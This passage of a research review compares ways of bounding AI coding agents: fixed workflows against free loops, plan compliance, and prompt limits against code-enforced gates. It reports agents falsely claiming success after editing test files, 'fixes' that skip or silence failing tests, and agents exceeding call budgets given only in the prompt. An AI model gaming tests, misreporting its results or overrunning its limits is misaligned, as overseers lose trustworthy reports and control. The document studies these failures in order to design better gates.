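Of Gemma's 50 failures after the check, 37 ended in an error or a timeout, for example because the robot tried to pick something up while its gripper was full. A harness can detect these and try something else. The other 13 trees ran to the end without achieving the goal, so a harness would need a separate check of the result to find them. *BTGenBot-2* (2026) describes a system that tries to recover from detectable failures. If an action fails and the tree's own fallbacks don't help, the model writes a replacement for part of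 the tree, which has to pass the original check before it runs.

Salfity and colleagues also gave the models ten requests that the robot couldn't carry out. The models refused only five to seven of them, depending on the model and the robot. In most of the other cases, they wrote a valid tree for something similar. For instance, a model told to call the elevator might have the robot drive to it and wait. The check can't catch this because the robot can perform every step.

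In *CommandSwarm*, Majeed and Majid (2026) used a similar check for groups of simulated robots and measured how often it accepted a small model's trees for 50 new commands. Extra training raised the acceptance rate from 0% to 72% when the prompt contained no example trees, and from 94% to 98% when it contained two. Majeed and Majid state that their system doesn't prove the robots will be safe while running. They compared the trees with reference versions instead of measuring how often the robots completed the job, so the acceptance rates are an upper limit on success.

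Formal verification allows stronger checks. *As You Wish* (2026) uses the SPIN model checker to verify farm robot missions generated by a language model. *BehaVerify* (2026) presents a tool that verifies behaviour trees themselves. Such a tool could, in principle, prove that a repair tree never submits a patch before running the tests.

Even a proof like that depends on the tree having the right conditions. *ORDER* (Sathi and Tiwari, 2026) tested trees for handling objects in a safe order. If one object was on top of another, the tree had to check that the robot could reach the lower one. The paper reports how many trees included such a check, but cautions that this doesn't show that the check was for the right object. A repair tree could have the same flaw if the model wrote its own scope condition and listed the wrong folder. The tree would pass every check on its form, but the guard would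 protect files that were never in danger. The list of permitted files therefore has to come from a person or from code that the model can't change.

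## Does a fixed order of steps repair more faults?

In most comparisons using recent models, an agent that chooses its own steps does better than a fully fixed pipeline. These comparisons rarely show that the order of steps caused the difference, because the systems usually also differ in tools, prompts and budgets. The evidence is better for using fixed steps before the agent starts and after it finishes.

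### Four designs on 19 vulnerabilities

In March 2026 Xu and colleagues published the most direct comparison, which tested four designs on 19 vulnerabilities in six Java projects from the AI Cyber Challenge. They built three in one framework: a fixed workflow; a single agent with purpose-built tools for searching, editing and testing; and a multi-agent system that split the work between specialist agents. They ran each of these with both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The fourth design, Claude Code, used only Sonnet 4.5.

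Every system received the source code, an input that caused the crash, the project's tests and the code change that had introduced the fault. A patch counted as correct if it stopped the crash and passed the tests.

The table gives the results. The medians come from the paper's figures for each fault. They cover only successful repairs and leave out two faults that at most one configuration fixed.

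| Design | Model | Faults fixed | Median tokens | Median minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Sonnet 4.5 | 16 | 179,000 | 6 |
| Single agent | Sonnet 4.5 | 13 | 95,000 | 9 |
| Fixed workflow | Sonnet 4.5 | 10 | 37,000 | 12 |
| Multi-agent | Sonnet 4.5 | 8 | 111,000 | 8 |
| Multi-agent | GPT-5 | 13 | 92,000 | 12 |
| Single agent | GPT-5 | 12 | 10,000 | 8 |
| Fixed workflow | GPT-5 | 12 | 8,000 | 15 |

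Each median covers a different set of faults, so a fairer comparison uses the nine that both Claude Code and the Sonnet 4.5 workflow repaired. On those, Claude Code used about six times as many tokens as the workflow but took 60% as long. Some of this speed came from checking less. Xu and colleagues note that repeated builds and tests took up much of the other designs' time, while Claude Code had no built-in requirement to validate exhaustively.

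Splitting the work between agents had no consistent effect. Sonnet 4.5 scored much lower with the work split, while GPT-5 scored slightly higher. *AgenticRepair* (2026) reports a large benefit from its own multi-agent design. Its success rate on 200 known vulnerabilities fell by 44.5 percentage points when a single agent did all the work.

### How much 19 cases can show

Claude Code repaired 16 of the 19 faults and the fixed workflow repaired 10, but the difference falls just short of the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. Fisher's exact test, which calculates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, gives a p-value of about 0.08. That test treats the results as two separate groups of faults, but both systems attempted the same 19. A paired test accounts for this by counting only the faults that one system fixed and the other missed. Claude Code alone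 fixed seven and the workflow alone fixed one, which gives a p-value of about 0.07.

The single agent is a better comparison for the workflow because both ran in the same framework. With GPT-5, each fixed 12 faults, including three that the other missed. With Sonnet 4.5, the agent fixed 13 and the workflow fixed 10, a gap that chance could easily produce (p is about 0.5). Among the agents that chose their own steps, only Claude Code clearly beat the workflow. It also had a shell, could write its own scripts and worked from a different prompt, and any of these differences could explain its lead.

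Claude Code and both single agents repaired three faults in Apache Commons Compress that neither version of the workflow repaired. The GPT-5 agent needed about five minutes and at most 6,200 tokens for each, so these faults weren't hard for a system that could explore the code. The workflow had probably shown the model the wrong code. If so, showing it more functions might have solved the problem without changing the order of steps.

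The choice of tasks probably helped the workflow. Every system was told which code change had introduced the fault, so it had less searching to do than with an ordinary bug report. The researchers also had no obvious reason to favour Claude Code, since three of the four had worked on FuzzingBrain, the basis of the fixed workflow. But both models are over a year old, and a newer model might gain more from the freedom to choose its steps.

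### Three false reports of success

Claude Code reported success on all 19 faults, including the three where its patch failed the full tests or it had changed the test files. This is the most useful finding for anyone designing bounds, and it doesn't depend on comparing the designs.

A final gate would have rejected all three patches if it had run the same checks with the original test files instead of the altered versions in the agent's own folder. The gate alone would have left the score at 16, since it would only have changed three false successes to failures. To repair more faults, it would have had to send the errors back to the agent for another attempt.

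Claude Code stopped too early on a ZooKeeper fault in which a loop that counted colons never ended. Another attempt might well have fixed it, since all six other configurations did, including the three that used the same model. The GPT-5 workflow used 2,856 tokens and took 12 minutes, while the GPT-5 multi-agent system used 585,606 tokens and took 53 minutes. The multi-agent system called its reflection agent 15 times to analyse failed attempts, and its final patch made each search start after the last colon it had found. The workflow and the multi-agent system tested patches as a built-in step, and the single agent had a special tool for testing them.

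A gate like this wouldn't have caught a patch that passed the tests without fixing the cause. Some of Claude Code's 16 successes could be patches of this kind, which it also produced in the separate study of the AI Cyber Challenge.

Newer models still stop too early. *SWE-sweep* (2026) asked agents to find and fix as many bugs as they could in 100 code repositories. No run used up its budget of actions or time. The agents stopped because they judged their work finished, although 93.4% of the bugs had not been resolved by any model. Finding unreported bugs is harder than repairing a reported one, so agents may be better at judging when an ordinary repair is finished.

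### Larger tests with newer models

In 2024 and early 2025, fixed pipelines and agent loops solved about the same share of tasks. In *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared three systems that had run Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The agent OpenHands solved 53.0%, the fixed pipeline Agentless 50.8%, and a simple agent from Anthropic 49.0%. Agentless solved 30 tasks that neither agent solved. When it failed, it had often looked in the wrong place at the start, while the agents more often got stuck later, repeating the same actions.

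A more recent paper, *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (Smytzek, Eberlein and colleagues, 2026), compares five systems on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite, using Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3.5 27B, a smaller model that anyone can download. The table leaves out two of the systems because they could run the tests that decided their score.

| System | Haiku 4.5 | Qwen3.5 27B |
|---|---|---|
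| mini-swe-agent | 56.0% | 40.3% |
| SWE-agent | 53.3% | 23.0% |
| Agentless | 29.0% | 31.7% |

With Haiku 4.5, mini-swe-agent solved 81 more tasks than Agentless. Chance is unlikely to explain this, because repeated runs of the same system differed by at most seven tasks in total. (They differed more in which tasks they solved. With Qwen3.5, two runs of the same system disagreed on between 16 and 73 of the 300, the equivalent of one to five faults in a set of 19.)

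Agentless also gained nothing from a newer model. It solved 96 of the same 300 tasks with GPT-4o in 2024 but only 87 with Haiku 4.5, while SWE-agent rose from 55 to 160. Smytzek and colleagues had to run Agentless without its search for code similar to the bug report, because neither model supported it, and a few runs ended in errors. These problems may have lowered its score but probably don't explain the 73-task gap with SWE-agent. A pipeline whose prompts suited GPT-4o may restrict a better model too much for it to use its abilities.

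The main risk of a free loop is running out of tokens, as the results for Qwen3.5 show. SWE-agent did worse than Agentless, and 223 of its 300 runs ended because they reached the limit of about three million tokens. But mini-swe-agent did better than both with the same model, so the details of a loop can matter as much as the choice between a loop and a pipeline. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) lists SWE-bench Verified scores from 64.9% to 72.4% for Claude Sonnet 4 in three different loops.

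Smytzek and colleagues mainly tested a fixed first step. Before the repair starts, ordinary code compares a failing test run with passing ones and lists, in order, the points where the failing run behaves differently. The harness adds this diagnosis to the bug report. With Haiku 4.5, the diagnosis raised Agentless's score from 29.0% to 56.7%, about the same as mini-swe-agent's score without it. Mini-swe-agent reached 67.0% with the diagnosis.

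The benefit came from the diagnosis's content. When mini-swe-agent received a diagnosis of a different fault in the same project, it solved about as many tasks as with no diagnosis. The diagnoses relied on the project developers' tests for the fault, which usually don't exist yet when a new bug report arrives.

*SWE-Doctor* (2026) has the model write tests that reproduce the fault before it patches the code. A version that used these tests directly solved 60.0% of the tasks where the tests worked, more than mini-swe-agent did. On tasks where the tests kept failing even after a correct fix, that version did no better than mini-swe-agent, but the full system, which also diagnoses the fault from running code, still did better. A required first step can therefore help, but how much it helps depends on the quality of its output.

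### FlowAgent: a free loop with a fixed start and finish

Many teams now combine the two designs by putting an autonomous loop inside a few fixed steps. *Catching Developers in the Flow* (Ziftci, Greene and colleagues, 2026) describes FlowAgent, which Google uses to repair failing tests before a developer submits a code change.

FlowAgent first filters out unsuitable cases, such as tests that were already failing and changes to more than 100 files. It then gives a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro the test logs and the developer's change. The model can search, edit and test in any order, for up to 100 tool calls or 30 minutes. At the end, if the agent's last round of checks didn't include the tests, the harness runs them.

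The time limit reflects how soon developers return to their code. Half of them edit it again within about 27 minutes of learning that a test has failed, and a fix that arrives later may no longer apply. FlowAgent's median time to a successful fix is about ten minutes.

Three experienced developers examined FlowAgent's results for 195 test failures and judged 131 of the fixes correct, or 67%. FlowAgent has since attempted repairs on 781,874 code changes and produced a fix that passed the tests for 421,818 of them. It dropped the fixes that arrived too late and posted 295,508. Developers opened 65,069 of the posted fixes and applied 28,554, just under 10% of those posted. The other 90% were not necessarily wrong, since developers never opened most of them and sometimes typed in a correct fix by hand.

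Some rejected fixes show how an agent can pass a gate without repairing anything. One made the test program skip the failing test. Another wrapped the test's check in code that discarded any error. Google's team is adding a step to detect fixes that remove tests or undo the developer's own change.

FlowAgent can't avoid this problem by banning edits to test files. A developer who deliberately changes how a program behaves may have to update the tests too, so the correct fix is sometimes in the test. In the AI Cyber Challenge, by contrast, a repair system could assume the existing tests didn't need to change.

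Ziftci and colleagues showed that combining fixed steps with an agent loop is practical on a very large scale. They didn't compare FlowAgent with the same loop without the fixed steps, so we can't tell how many extra faults those steps repair.

### Kozuchi Agent: eight phases and eight attempts

*Kozuchi Agent* (Bahrami, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Fujitsu's research arm that follows a stricter order, dividing a repair into eight phases. The agent reproduces the fault, writes a test for it, finds the code responsible, finds existing tests that should keep passing, writes a patch, verifies it, closes the issue and writes a report. Within each phase, a loop based on mini-swe-agent lets the model choose its actions. When the model finishes a phase or gives up, the harness sends it to the next phase or to a preset fallback.

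This order allows some backtracking. The agent gave up on verifying a patch at least once in 18% of runs, and most of its repeated work consisted of going back and forth between fixing and verifying.

Kozuchi Agent also makes eight separate attempts at each task. Each attempt produces a patch and a set of tests, and the system runs every attempt's tests on every patch. Tests for the reported fault count for 30% of a patch's score, and tests for existing behaviour count for 70%. The system then submits the patch with the highest average score.

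With Qwen3.5 27B, the system solved 374 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified (74.8%). The next table shows how much the extra attempts and the selection method contributed. It uses Fujitsu's own scoring, under which the final system solved 376 tasks.

| Version | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| One attempt, average | 339 |
| Eight attempts, each patch judged only by its own tests | 346 |
| Eight attempts, first available patch | 362 |
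| Eight attempts, patches judged by all the tests | 376 |
| Perfect choice among the eight patches | 408 |

Selecting patches using tests from the same attempt worked worse than taking the first available patch. An agent that misunderstands a fault can make the same mistake in both the patch and its test. Tests from another attempt are more likely to expose the mistake, which is a good reason for a gate to use checks that the agent didn't write during the same run.

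The table shows the effects of an acceptance bound and a larger budget, but not of the eight phases, because every row includes them. Bahrami and colleagues say they haven't tested the system without the phases, so we don't know whether their order helps, hurts or makes no difference. The phases do make runs easier to inspect, which was one of the team's main aims.

### FuzzMedic: returning to an earlier state

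The strongest recent result for a structured system comes from a different kind of repair, fixing broken builds. OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that tests open-source projects with large numbers of generated inputs, can't test a project whose build is broken. *Keeping Fuzzers on Duty* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents FuzzMedic, which repairs these builds. Its code runs a cycle of fixed steps: finding the change that broke the build, looking up relevant advice, writing a patch, building the project and deciding whether to keep the result.

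FuzzMedic bases that last decision on how far the build gets through six stages, from setting up the environment to running the test program. If a patch gets the build to a later stage, FuzzMedic keeps it. If the build falls back a stage, or makes no progress for two rounds in a row, FuzzMedic restores an earlier version of the files.

One project, toml_edit, had two faults. The build couldn't fetch the source code, and once that worked, it failed while linking the compiled parts. The other systems alternated between the two faults without keeping their fixes, but FuzzMedic kept the first repair as it worked on the second.

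FuzzMedic repaired 62 of 128 broken builds. CompileAgent, an agent for compiling software, repaired 27, and Agentless repaired 10. All three used DeepSeek V4 Flash, but with different budgets. FuzzMedic's lead over CompileAgent depends on the token and time limits. When Zhao and colleagues gave each system one million tokens and 15 minutes per build, CompileAgent repaired 16 builds and FuzzMedic repaired 11. With eight million tokens and 90 minutes, FuzzMedic repaired 59 and CompileAgent repaired 25.

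FuzzMedic repaired 35 of 64 builds, while a bare agent loop with the same model, final check and number of rounds repaired only four. But the bare loop also lacked FuzzMedic's advice, memory and method of restoring files. The limit of eight rounds may also favour a system that does several jobs in each round over a simple loop.

Zhao and colleagues also removed FuzzMedic's parts one at a time. Repairs fell from 62 to 42 without the ability to restore earlier files, to 46 without the search for the harmful change, to 51 without the memory and to 52 without the advice. These results support the idea that code should preserve progress and undo damage, much as a robot's sequencer recovers from a failed action. They don't show that FuzzMedic's steps must come in their current order, because no version used a different order. The final scores may also be slightly too high, since the researchers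 chose the time and round limits using the same 128 builds.

### Adding one check to the same agent

Prifti, De Meo and Provetti (2026), in *Specifying AI-SDLC Processes*, come closer to isolating the effect of a workflow. They ran the same coding agent with and without an enforced check after each patch. The check rejected patches that were too large or touched unrelated code, and the agent had up to four attempts. In the largest run, on 191 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the check raised the success rate from 50.3% to 67.0%. Putting the same advice in the prompt without enforcing it made no difference.

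Prifti and colleagues scored this run again and got rates of 49.7% and 60.7%, so the size of the gain is uncertain. A simple script that ran the same check and retries reached 59.7%, almost as good as their full workflow system. With a much weaker model, the check produced no significant gain, because the agent usually couldn't turn criticism into a correct patch.

The plain agent may also have been a weak baseline. It solved 50.0% of a 98-task sample with DeepSeek V4 Pro, but 59.6% of nearly the same tasks with the cheaper V4 Flash. Some of the gain may therefore have come from correcting problems that a better loop wouldn't have had.

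The experiment added a check and extra attempts, so it is better evidence for an acceptance bound than for a fixed order. An earlier version of the workflow changed the order by making the agent write a specification before it started, which led to larger patches and fewer solved tasks.

### An experiment on order alone

None of these studies varies only the order of steps. *DEIA* (2026) compares a crash-repair workflow with an earlier one from the same team and states that several factors change together. The same is true of most of the comparisons above.

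A fair test would give every version the same model, tools, instructions and token budget. All versions would also face the same final gate, with original test files that the agent couldn't change. Only the permitted order would differ:

- In the free version, the agent could take any step at any time.
- In the strict version, it would have to reproduce the fault, find the code, patch it and run the tests, and could only start again from the beginning after a failure.
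- In the flexible version, it would follow the same order but could return to any earlier step.

If the strict version did worse than the free one but the flexible version did not, the harm would come from being unable to return to an earlier step rather than from the order itself.

The test would need far more than 19 tasks. Suppose two versions get different results on 15% of tasks, and one has a true solve rate five percentage points higher. Researchers would need about 470 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance threshold. They should also run each version several times, since even identical systems get different results on many tasks.

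SWE-bench Pro could show a larger difference than SWE-bench Verified. Its larger repairs would also test the strict version where it is most likely to do badly, because an agent's first guess at a fault's location is more often wrong when the repair spans several files.

Kozuchi Agent would be a convenient place to start. Its phases are already separate from its tools and its method for choosing patches, and Bahrami and colleagues list a version without the phases as future work.

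## Do models keep to bounds they are only told about?

Models follow much of what a prompt tells them, but they also skip steps and sometimes far exceed a stated limit. How much this matters depends on the bound, since an agent may have a good reason to reorder its steps but seldom has one to exceed its budget or edit a forbidden file.

### A plan as a program or as advice

Robotics researchers had a similar argument in the 1980s. *What are plans for?* (Agre and Chapman, 1988) contrasts two ways of using a plan. When the plan is a program, a planner writes a list of basic actions and a simple executive carries them out mechanically, stopping and returning control to the planner if something goes wrong. A plan used as communication is more like spoken directions. The agent treats it as one source of information among several and keeps deciding what to do as it goes.

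Agre and Chapman doubted that plans could work as programs outside very simple worlds. Slow planning and unexpected changes would cause trouble, as they did for sense-plan-act robots. A mechanical executive also needs every detail spelled out and can't work out which real object a word in the plan refers to.

A planner for fetching a pen from the kitchen might add a branch in case the kitchen door is closed, but it can't list every place where a pen might turn up on the way. Replanning after each failure helps only partly. Agre and Chapman compared it to waiting for your car to hit something before you steer. A repair pipeline that restarts only when its tests fail has much the same weakness.

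A fixed workflow is a program in this sense, because code carries out its steps regardless of any information the model has gathered. A plan in a prompt is advice that the model reads along with the bug report, the source code and the test results before choosing an action. By then the model may have more information about the fault than the person who wrote the plan did, so departing from the plan isn't necessarily a mistake.

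This argument assumes that whoever uses the plan is sensible. Agre and Chapman's program, Pengi, played a fast video game without a plan, so it couldn't show how well a machine would use one as advice.

### How to score a run against its plan

Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) tested this for software repair in *From Plan to Action*, analysing 21,120 runs of SWE-agent. The runs used GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small, none of which is among the strongest models today. Most of the runs were on 497 tasks from SWE-bench Verified.

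SWE-agent's standard prompt suggests a plan with four phases: navigation (finding the relevant code), reproduction, patching and validation. Liu and colleagues used a program to label every action with its phase. When two of the researchers labelled 320 actions by hand, they agreed almost perfectly with each other and with the program.

They then scored each run on three measures. Let Φ be the set of m phases in the plan, and A the set of phases that appear in the run.

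- **Phase compliance** is |Φ ∩ A| / |Φ|, the share of planned phases that the agent carried out at least once.
- **Order compliance** is L / m, where L is the largest number of planned phases whose first appearances follow the planned order.
- **Phase fidelity** is |Φ| / |Φ ∪ A|, which falls if the agent adds phases that the plan doesn't include.

The overall score is the geometric mean of the three, which is the cube root of their product. A low score on one measure therefore pulls the whole score down, even if the other two are perfect.

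In one of the paper's examples, the agent began with a reproduction test and rewrote it several times. It first navigated the code at step 5, patched it at step 8 and validated the patch at step 10. All four phases appear, so phase compliance is 1. Reproduction, patching and validation came in the planned order but navigation came late, so order compliance is 3/4. If the agent did nothing outside the plan, its fidelity is 1 and its overall score is (1 × 0.75 × 1)^(1/3), or about 0.91.

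Another agent went straight from navigation to a patch and submitted it. Its run scored 0.5 for phases, 0.5 for order and 1 for fidelity, which gives 0.63 overall. Both runs failed to fix the fault.

The scores need careful interpretation because a skipped phase lowers both phase and order compliance. Running the project's existing tests also lowers fidelity, although it is usually good practice. When the researchers added those tests to the plan, fidelity rose to 1.00 for every model.

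### Eight versions of the plan

Liu and colleagues compared the standard plan with no plan and with six variations. The table shows how each change affected the number of SWE-bench Verified tasks the agents solved.

| Change to the standard plan | Effect on tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No plan at all | Fewer for all four models, with the largest drop for DeepSeek-R1 |
| No reproduction phase | Fewer for all four models |
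| No validation phase | Far fewer for GPT-5 mini, slightly fewer for DeepSeek-V3 |
| Existing tests added at the start and end | Slightly fewer for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small, a larger drop for DeepSeek-V3 |
| Summary of changes added at the end | Little change, except a large drop for DeepSeek-R1 |
| Patch before reproduction | Slightly more for DeepSeek-V3, fewer for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small |
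| Standard plan repeated every five steps | More for all four models |

The standard plan helped the two DeepSeek models most, although they often skipped its phases. Without it, they usually just searched and patched, and their runs were shorter. Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini followed most of the standard sequence even without a plan, presumably because they had learned it in training.

Liu and colleagues conclude that a poor plan does more harm than no plan. This may be partly because models treat a phase missing from the plan as an instruction to skip it. Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini reproduced the fault more consistently with no plan than with a plan that left out only the reproduction phase.

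DeepSeek-R1's results are weaker evidence for this conclusion because they may reflect how easily one model's formatting breaks more than the quality of the plans. When the reproduction phase was removed, the model wrote its tool calls as ordinary text in 349 tasks, so the harness couldn't run them. A request for a closing summary, which should have been harmless, led to similar failures in 413 tasks.

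Sensible additions to a plan can also distract a model. DeepSeek-V3 followed the longer plan by running the existing tests early, and their lengthy output led it to work on problems with the test setup instead of the reported fault.

When the plan called for patching first, Devstral-small often reproduced the fault before patching anyway. The researchers interpret this as agents choosing an order that works better. It could equally be habit, since the model follows the same order without a plan.

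Reminders were the most useful change and added little overhead. All four models solved more tasks with them, although the compliance score clearly rose only for DeepSeek-V3. The reminders may have worked mainly by bringing the model back from side issues. A harness can insert them automatically, which guarantees that the model receives them but not that it follows them.

On the harder SWE-bench Pro, compliance fell by 13% on average. The average covers only 31 tasks, because the researchers kept just those that at least one model had solved with the standard plan. On these tasks, the DeepSeek models mostly searched and patched repeatedly, often without reaching validation. If this pattern holds more widely, agents are most likely to skip the final check on difficult repairs, where a wrong patch is also more likely.

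### Why following the plan doesn't always help

With Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1, runs that solved the task had significantly higher compliance scores than runs that failed. DeepSeek-V3 showed no clear relationship between compliance and success. GPT-5 mini's failed runs followed the plan slightly more closely than its successful ones, but that difference could be due to chance.

GPT-5 mini often skipped reproduction on easy tasks and followed the plan more closely on hard ones. That difference alone can make a harmless plan look harmful. Suppose a model follows the plan on 90% of hard tasks and 50% of easy ones, and solves 30% of hard tasks and 80% of easy ones whether it follows the plan or not. With equal numbers of hard and easy tasks, it solves 48% of the tasks where it follows the plan and 72% of those where it doesn't. The experiments that changed the plan are better evidence, because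 they tested every version on the same tasks.

A model can also carry out a planned step badly. Without a plan, each of the four models solved between 11 and 34 tasks that it had failed with the standard plan. Between 4 and 16 of these remained after the researchers allowed for chance differences between runs. In the cases they examined, the standard plan led the model to write an incorrect reproduction test, and the model then kept changing its patch to satisfy that test. Without the plan, it skipped the test and wrote a correct patch, though it may have remembered the answer from its training data.

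Liu and colleagues therefore recommend using compliance to monitor an agent rather than maximising it as a score. For example, a harness could remind an agent to validate its work when it is about to submit without doing so, but ignore an extra test run.

### Instruction files and stated limits on scope

Many developers keep standing rules in a file such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the coding agent loads at the start of each session. Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, compared 621 versions of such files with 6,541 code changes that agents made in 268 projects. They selected explicit instructions and had a model write a small program to check each one. They accepted a program only if it passed enough test cases and a second, independently written program supported it.

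The agents followed the instructions more often than not, but they followed some consistently and others almost never. An average would hide this difference, since an agent that always follows half of its rules and never follows the other half would average 50%. Compliance also varied with the type of instruction and with the agent.

This kind of study can't show that the file caused the behaviour, because an agent might have used the project's usual test framework without being told. It also covers only rules that leave evidence in the finished code. A code change can show whether an agent edited a forbidden file, but not whether it ran the tests before or after its last edit. The study is therefore more informative about bounds on scope than on order or budget.

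Telling an agent what is out of scope can make it much less likely to go beyond a request. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (Abdo and Brom, 2026) summarises an experiment by Qu and colleagues on 76 pairs of harmless tasks. Claude Code, running the model GLM-4.6, went beyond the request in none of the tasks when the prompt stated what was out of scope, and in 17.1% when the researchers removed that statement. This is strong evidence for telling an agent its limits, although a true rate of up to about 4% could still produce no violations in 76 attempts.

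Keeping several rules at once is harder. Abdo and Brom also cite ANCHOR, which tests whether coding agents follow rules about scope, order, validation, tools and reporting. The best system followed 70.1% of the individual rules, but only 19.0% of tasks met every scored requirement. Failures compound across rules, as they do across the steps of a long repair. An agent that kept each rule 70% of the time would keep all of five independent rules only 17% of the time.

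Models can also make mistakes by following a written rule. In another experiment that Abdo and Brom cite, Claude Code and Codex followed an outdated instruction file instead of the existing code in 90.1% of their choices when no extra instruction corrected this. A team that relies on written instructions therefore has to keep them up to date.

### The same limit in a prompt and in code

*Designing Collaborative AI-Driven Workflows for Scientific Software Engineering* (Dhruv, Knobbe and colleagues, 2026) comes close to directly comparing limits that agents are only told about with limits that are enforced. Its agents translated a particle physics program from Fortran to C++. Each translated file had to reproduce the original's numerical results, which is similar to the check in a repair task. One agent wrote the code and another reviewed it, for up to five cycles.

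The researchers built this loop twice, once in their own harness, CodeScribe, and once in Claude Code. CodeScribe inspects every tool call before running it. It caps the number of model calls, blocks commands that aren't on a list and protects certain files. When it rejects a call, it returns an error message so that the model can try something else. The Claude Code version puts the rules in the prompt and gives the agents an unrestricted shell.

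The writing agents in Claude Code were given their limit only in the prompt, and they often exceeded it. One made 67 model calls in a phase that allowed 30. No phase in CodeScribe exceeded its limit, but its code enforces the limit, so the size of the overruns in Claude Code is the more useful finding.

The effect on the work was less clear. The table compares the runs that used the same models in both harnesses.

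| Model | Limits | Runs | Files finished per run | Cost per file | Minutes per file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | In code | 3 | 12 to 15 | $0.95 to $1.07 | 2.9 to 3.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | In the prompt | 2 | 13 to 15 | $1.18 to $1.88 | 4.6 to 6.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | In code | 2 | 3 | $1.94 to $2.09 | 11.5 to 11.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | In the prompt | 1 | 3 | $1.12 | 7.7 |

With Opus 5, the enforced limits saved time and money but didn't lead to more finished files. With Sonnet 5, the version with limits in the prompt was cheaper. Sonnet 5's commands failed more often in CodeScribe, partly because of the restricted shell, and each rejection used a model call. There were few runs, and the harnesses also differed in their tools and how they stored earlier text, so we can't attribute the differences in cost to enforcement alone.

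A harness can back up an instruction with a hard limit. *RADAgent* (2026) describes a genomics agent that tended to repeat the same tool call. When the harness detected this, it told the model to stop and summarise, which ended the repetition in 12 of 14 cases. The other two continued until a fixed cap on calls stopped them.

### Gates in a business workflow of over 200 steps

The largest reported gain from enforcement comes from the Chinese telecommunications company ZTE. *Co-Sight Harness* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns customers' requirements into technical designs in over 200 steps. The designs are documents, so no test suite can check whether they are right.

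ZTE's original system was a single agent with a long prompt. The new harness keeps the workflow and its current state outside the model. A state machine rejects any move that the workflow doesn't allow, and each activity ends with a gate that checks the output. For instance, a gate might require a certain number of files with a minimum number of lines. If the output fails, the agent receives the reason and tries again, up to three times.

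On 120 cases, the share of jobs that finished without human help rose from 50% to 100%, and the average time fell from 440 to 159 minutes. The model stayed the same, but ZTE also gave it much better access to company knowledge. The old search had missed a lot of relevant material because customers and developers use different words for the same things. We therefore can't tell from the overall gain how much enforcement contributed.

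In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues added each change on its own. The quality score in the table, F1, is highest when the output contains everything in the reference answer and nothing else.

| Version | Finished without help | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent with a long prompt | 50% | 0.27 |
| Gates, stored state and state machine added | 75% | 0.33 |
| Better search for knowledge added | 60% | 0.52 |
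| Both added | 90% | 0.57 |
| Longer prompt and more retries instead | 60% | 0.34 |

Enforcement increased the number of finished jobs the most, while knowledge improved their content the most. The longer prompt used as much computing power as the version with both changes but finished far fewer jobs. A second experiment removed one part of the full system at a time. Completion fell from 88.3% to 65.8% without the gates and retries, but only to 84.2% without the better search.

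These results support enforced gates, with two reservations. A job counted as finished if its final document passed an acceptance check, which favours a system that sends work back until it passes similar checks. The longer prompt also may not have contained the same rules as the gates, so this isn't a pure test of telling a model the rules against enforcing them.

Wang and colleagues describe the two experiments as independent, with different cases, yet the original agent has exactly the same completion rate, quality score and average time in both. Its completion rate and time are also the same as in the original deployment. Separate measurements would normally differ a little, so the sizes of the effects are less certain than the table suggests.

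The system's cap on retries may be only advisory. According to the paper, the released software enforces the requirement for a final verdict but treats the retry cap as a "design contract". Enforcing a cap like this requires code that counts the attempts.

### Persuasion, preparation and controls the agent can't edit

Hartman (2026), in *Introducing Consort*, sorts coding frameworks by what an agent can ignore. The first mode of enforcement is persuasion, which means giving the model rules in words. Hartman's example is superpowers, a set of written skills that firmly tells the agent to write tests first. The model can still skip or weaken the tests.

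The second mode is front-loaded structure. In GitHub's Spec Kit, the developer and the agent write a detailed specification and a task list, and checklists test their quality. The framework then relies largely on the agent to build what these documents describe. In the third mode, controls that the agent can't edit constrain it while it works.

Hartman's framework, Consort, uses this third mode. A program decides which step comes next, and a person must approve each major decision. Consort locks the approved tests while the agent works on a feature, and it records success only when those tests pass in a separate test runner against a temporary copy of a real database. If a later feature deliberately changes how the program behaves, a special step can update only the affected tests.

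That exception would help when the correct fix is in the test, as it sometimes was for Google's FlowAgent. It would also have stopped Claude Code from changing the test files in Xu and colleagues' experiment.

Hartman's three modes are useful labels, but the first two have more in common than the list suggests, because even a carefully checked specification is an advisory plan once the agent starts writing code. It may be much better advice than a short prompt, and good advice can matter more than enforcement if the model tends to follow it. Hartman accepts that lighter frameworks suit some projects, and treats the claim that enforcement produces better code as a hypothesis for a future experiment. As Consort's developer, Hartman has a stake in the result.

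### What code can enforce exactly

Each of the four kinds of bound has a part that code can enforce exactly and a purpose that it can only approximate.

| Bound | Exact | Approximate |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | The agent makes no more than 30 model calls | The agent stops when more attempts wouldn't help |
| Order | A test run comes before submission | The agent understands the fault before it edits |
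| Scope | The agent can't write to the payment folder | The edit doesn't affect payments |
| Acceptance | The chosen tests pass on the final code | The fault is gone and nothing else has broken |

Budgets are the easiest bounds to enforce. *LLM-as-Code* (2026) points out that a loop in code can guarantee an exact number of repetitions, while a model that decides when to continue can't. *Don't Regenerate, Debug* (2026) describes a repair agent for code that runs on specialised AI chips. Its harness enforces a time limit and caps of 240 turns per session, 600 turns per task and five rounds of repair, regardless of what the agent reports.

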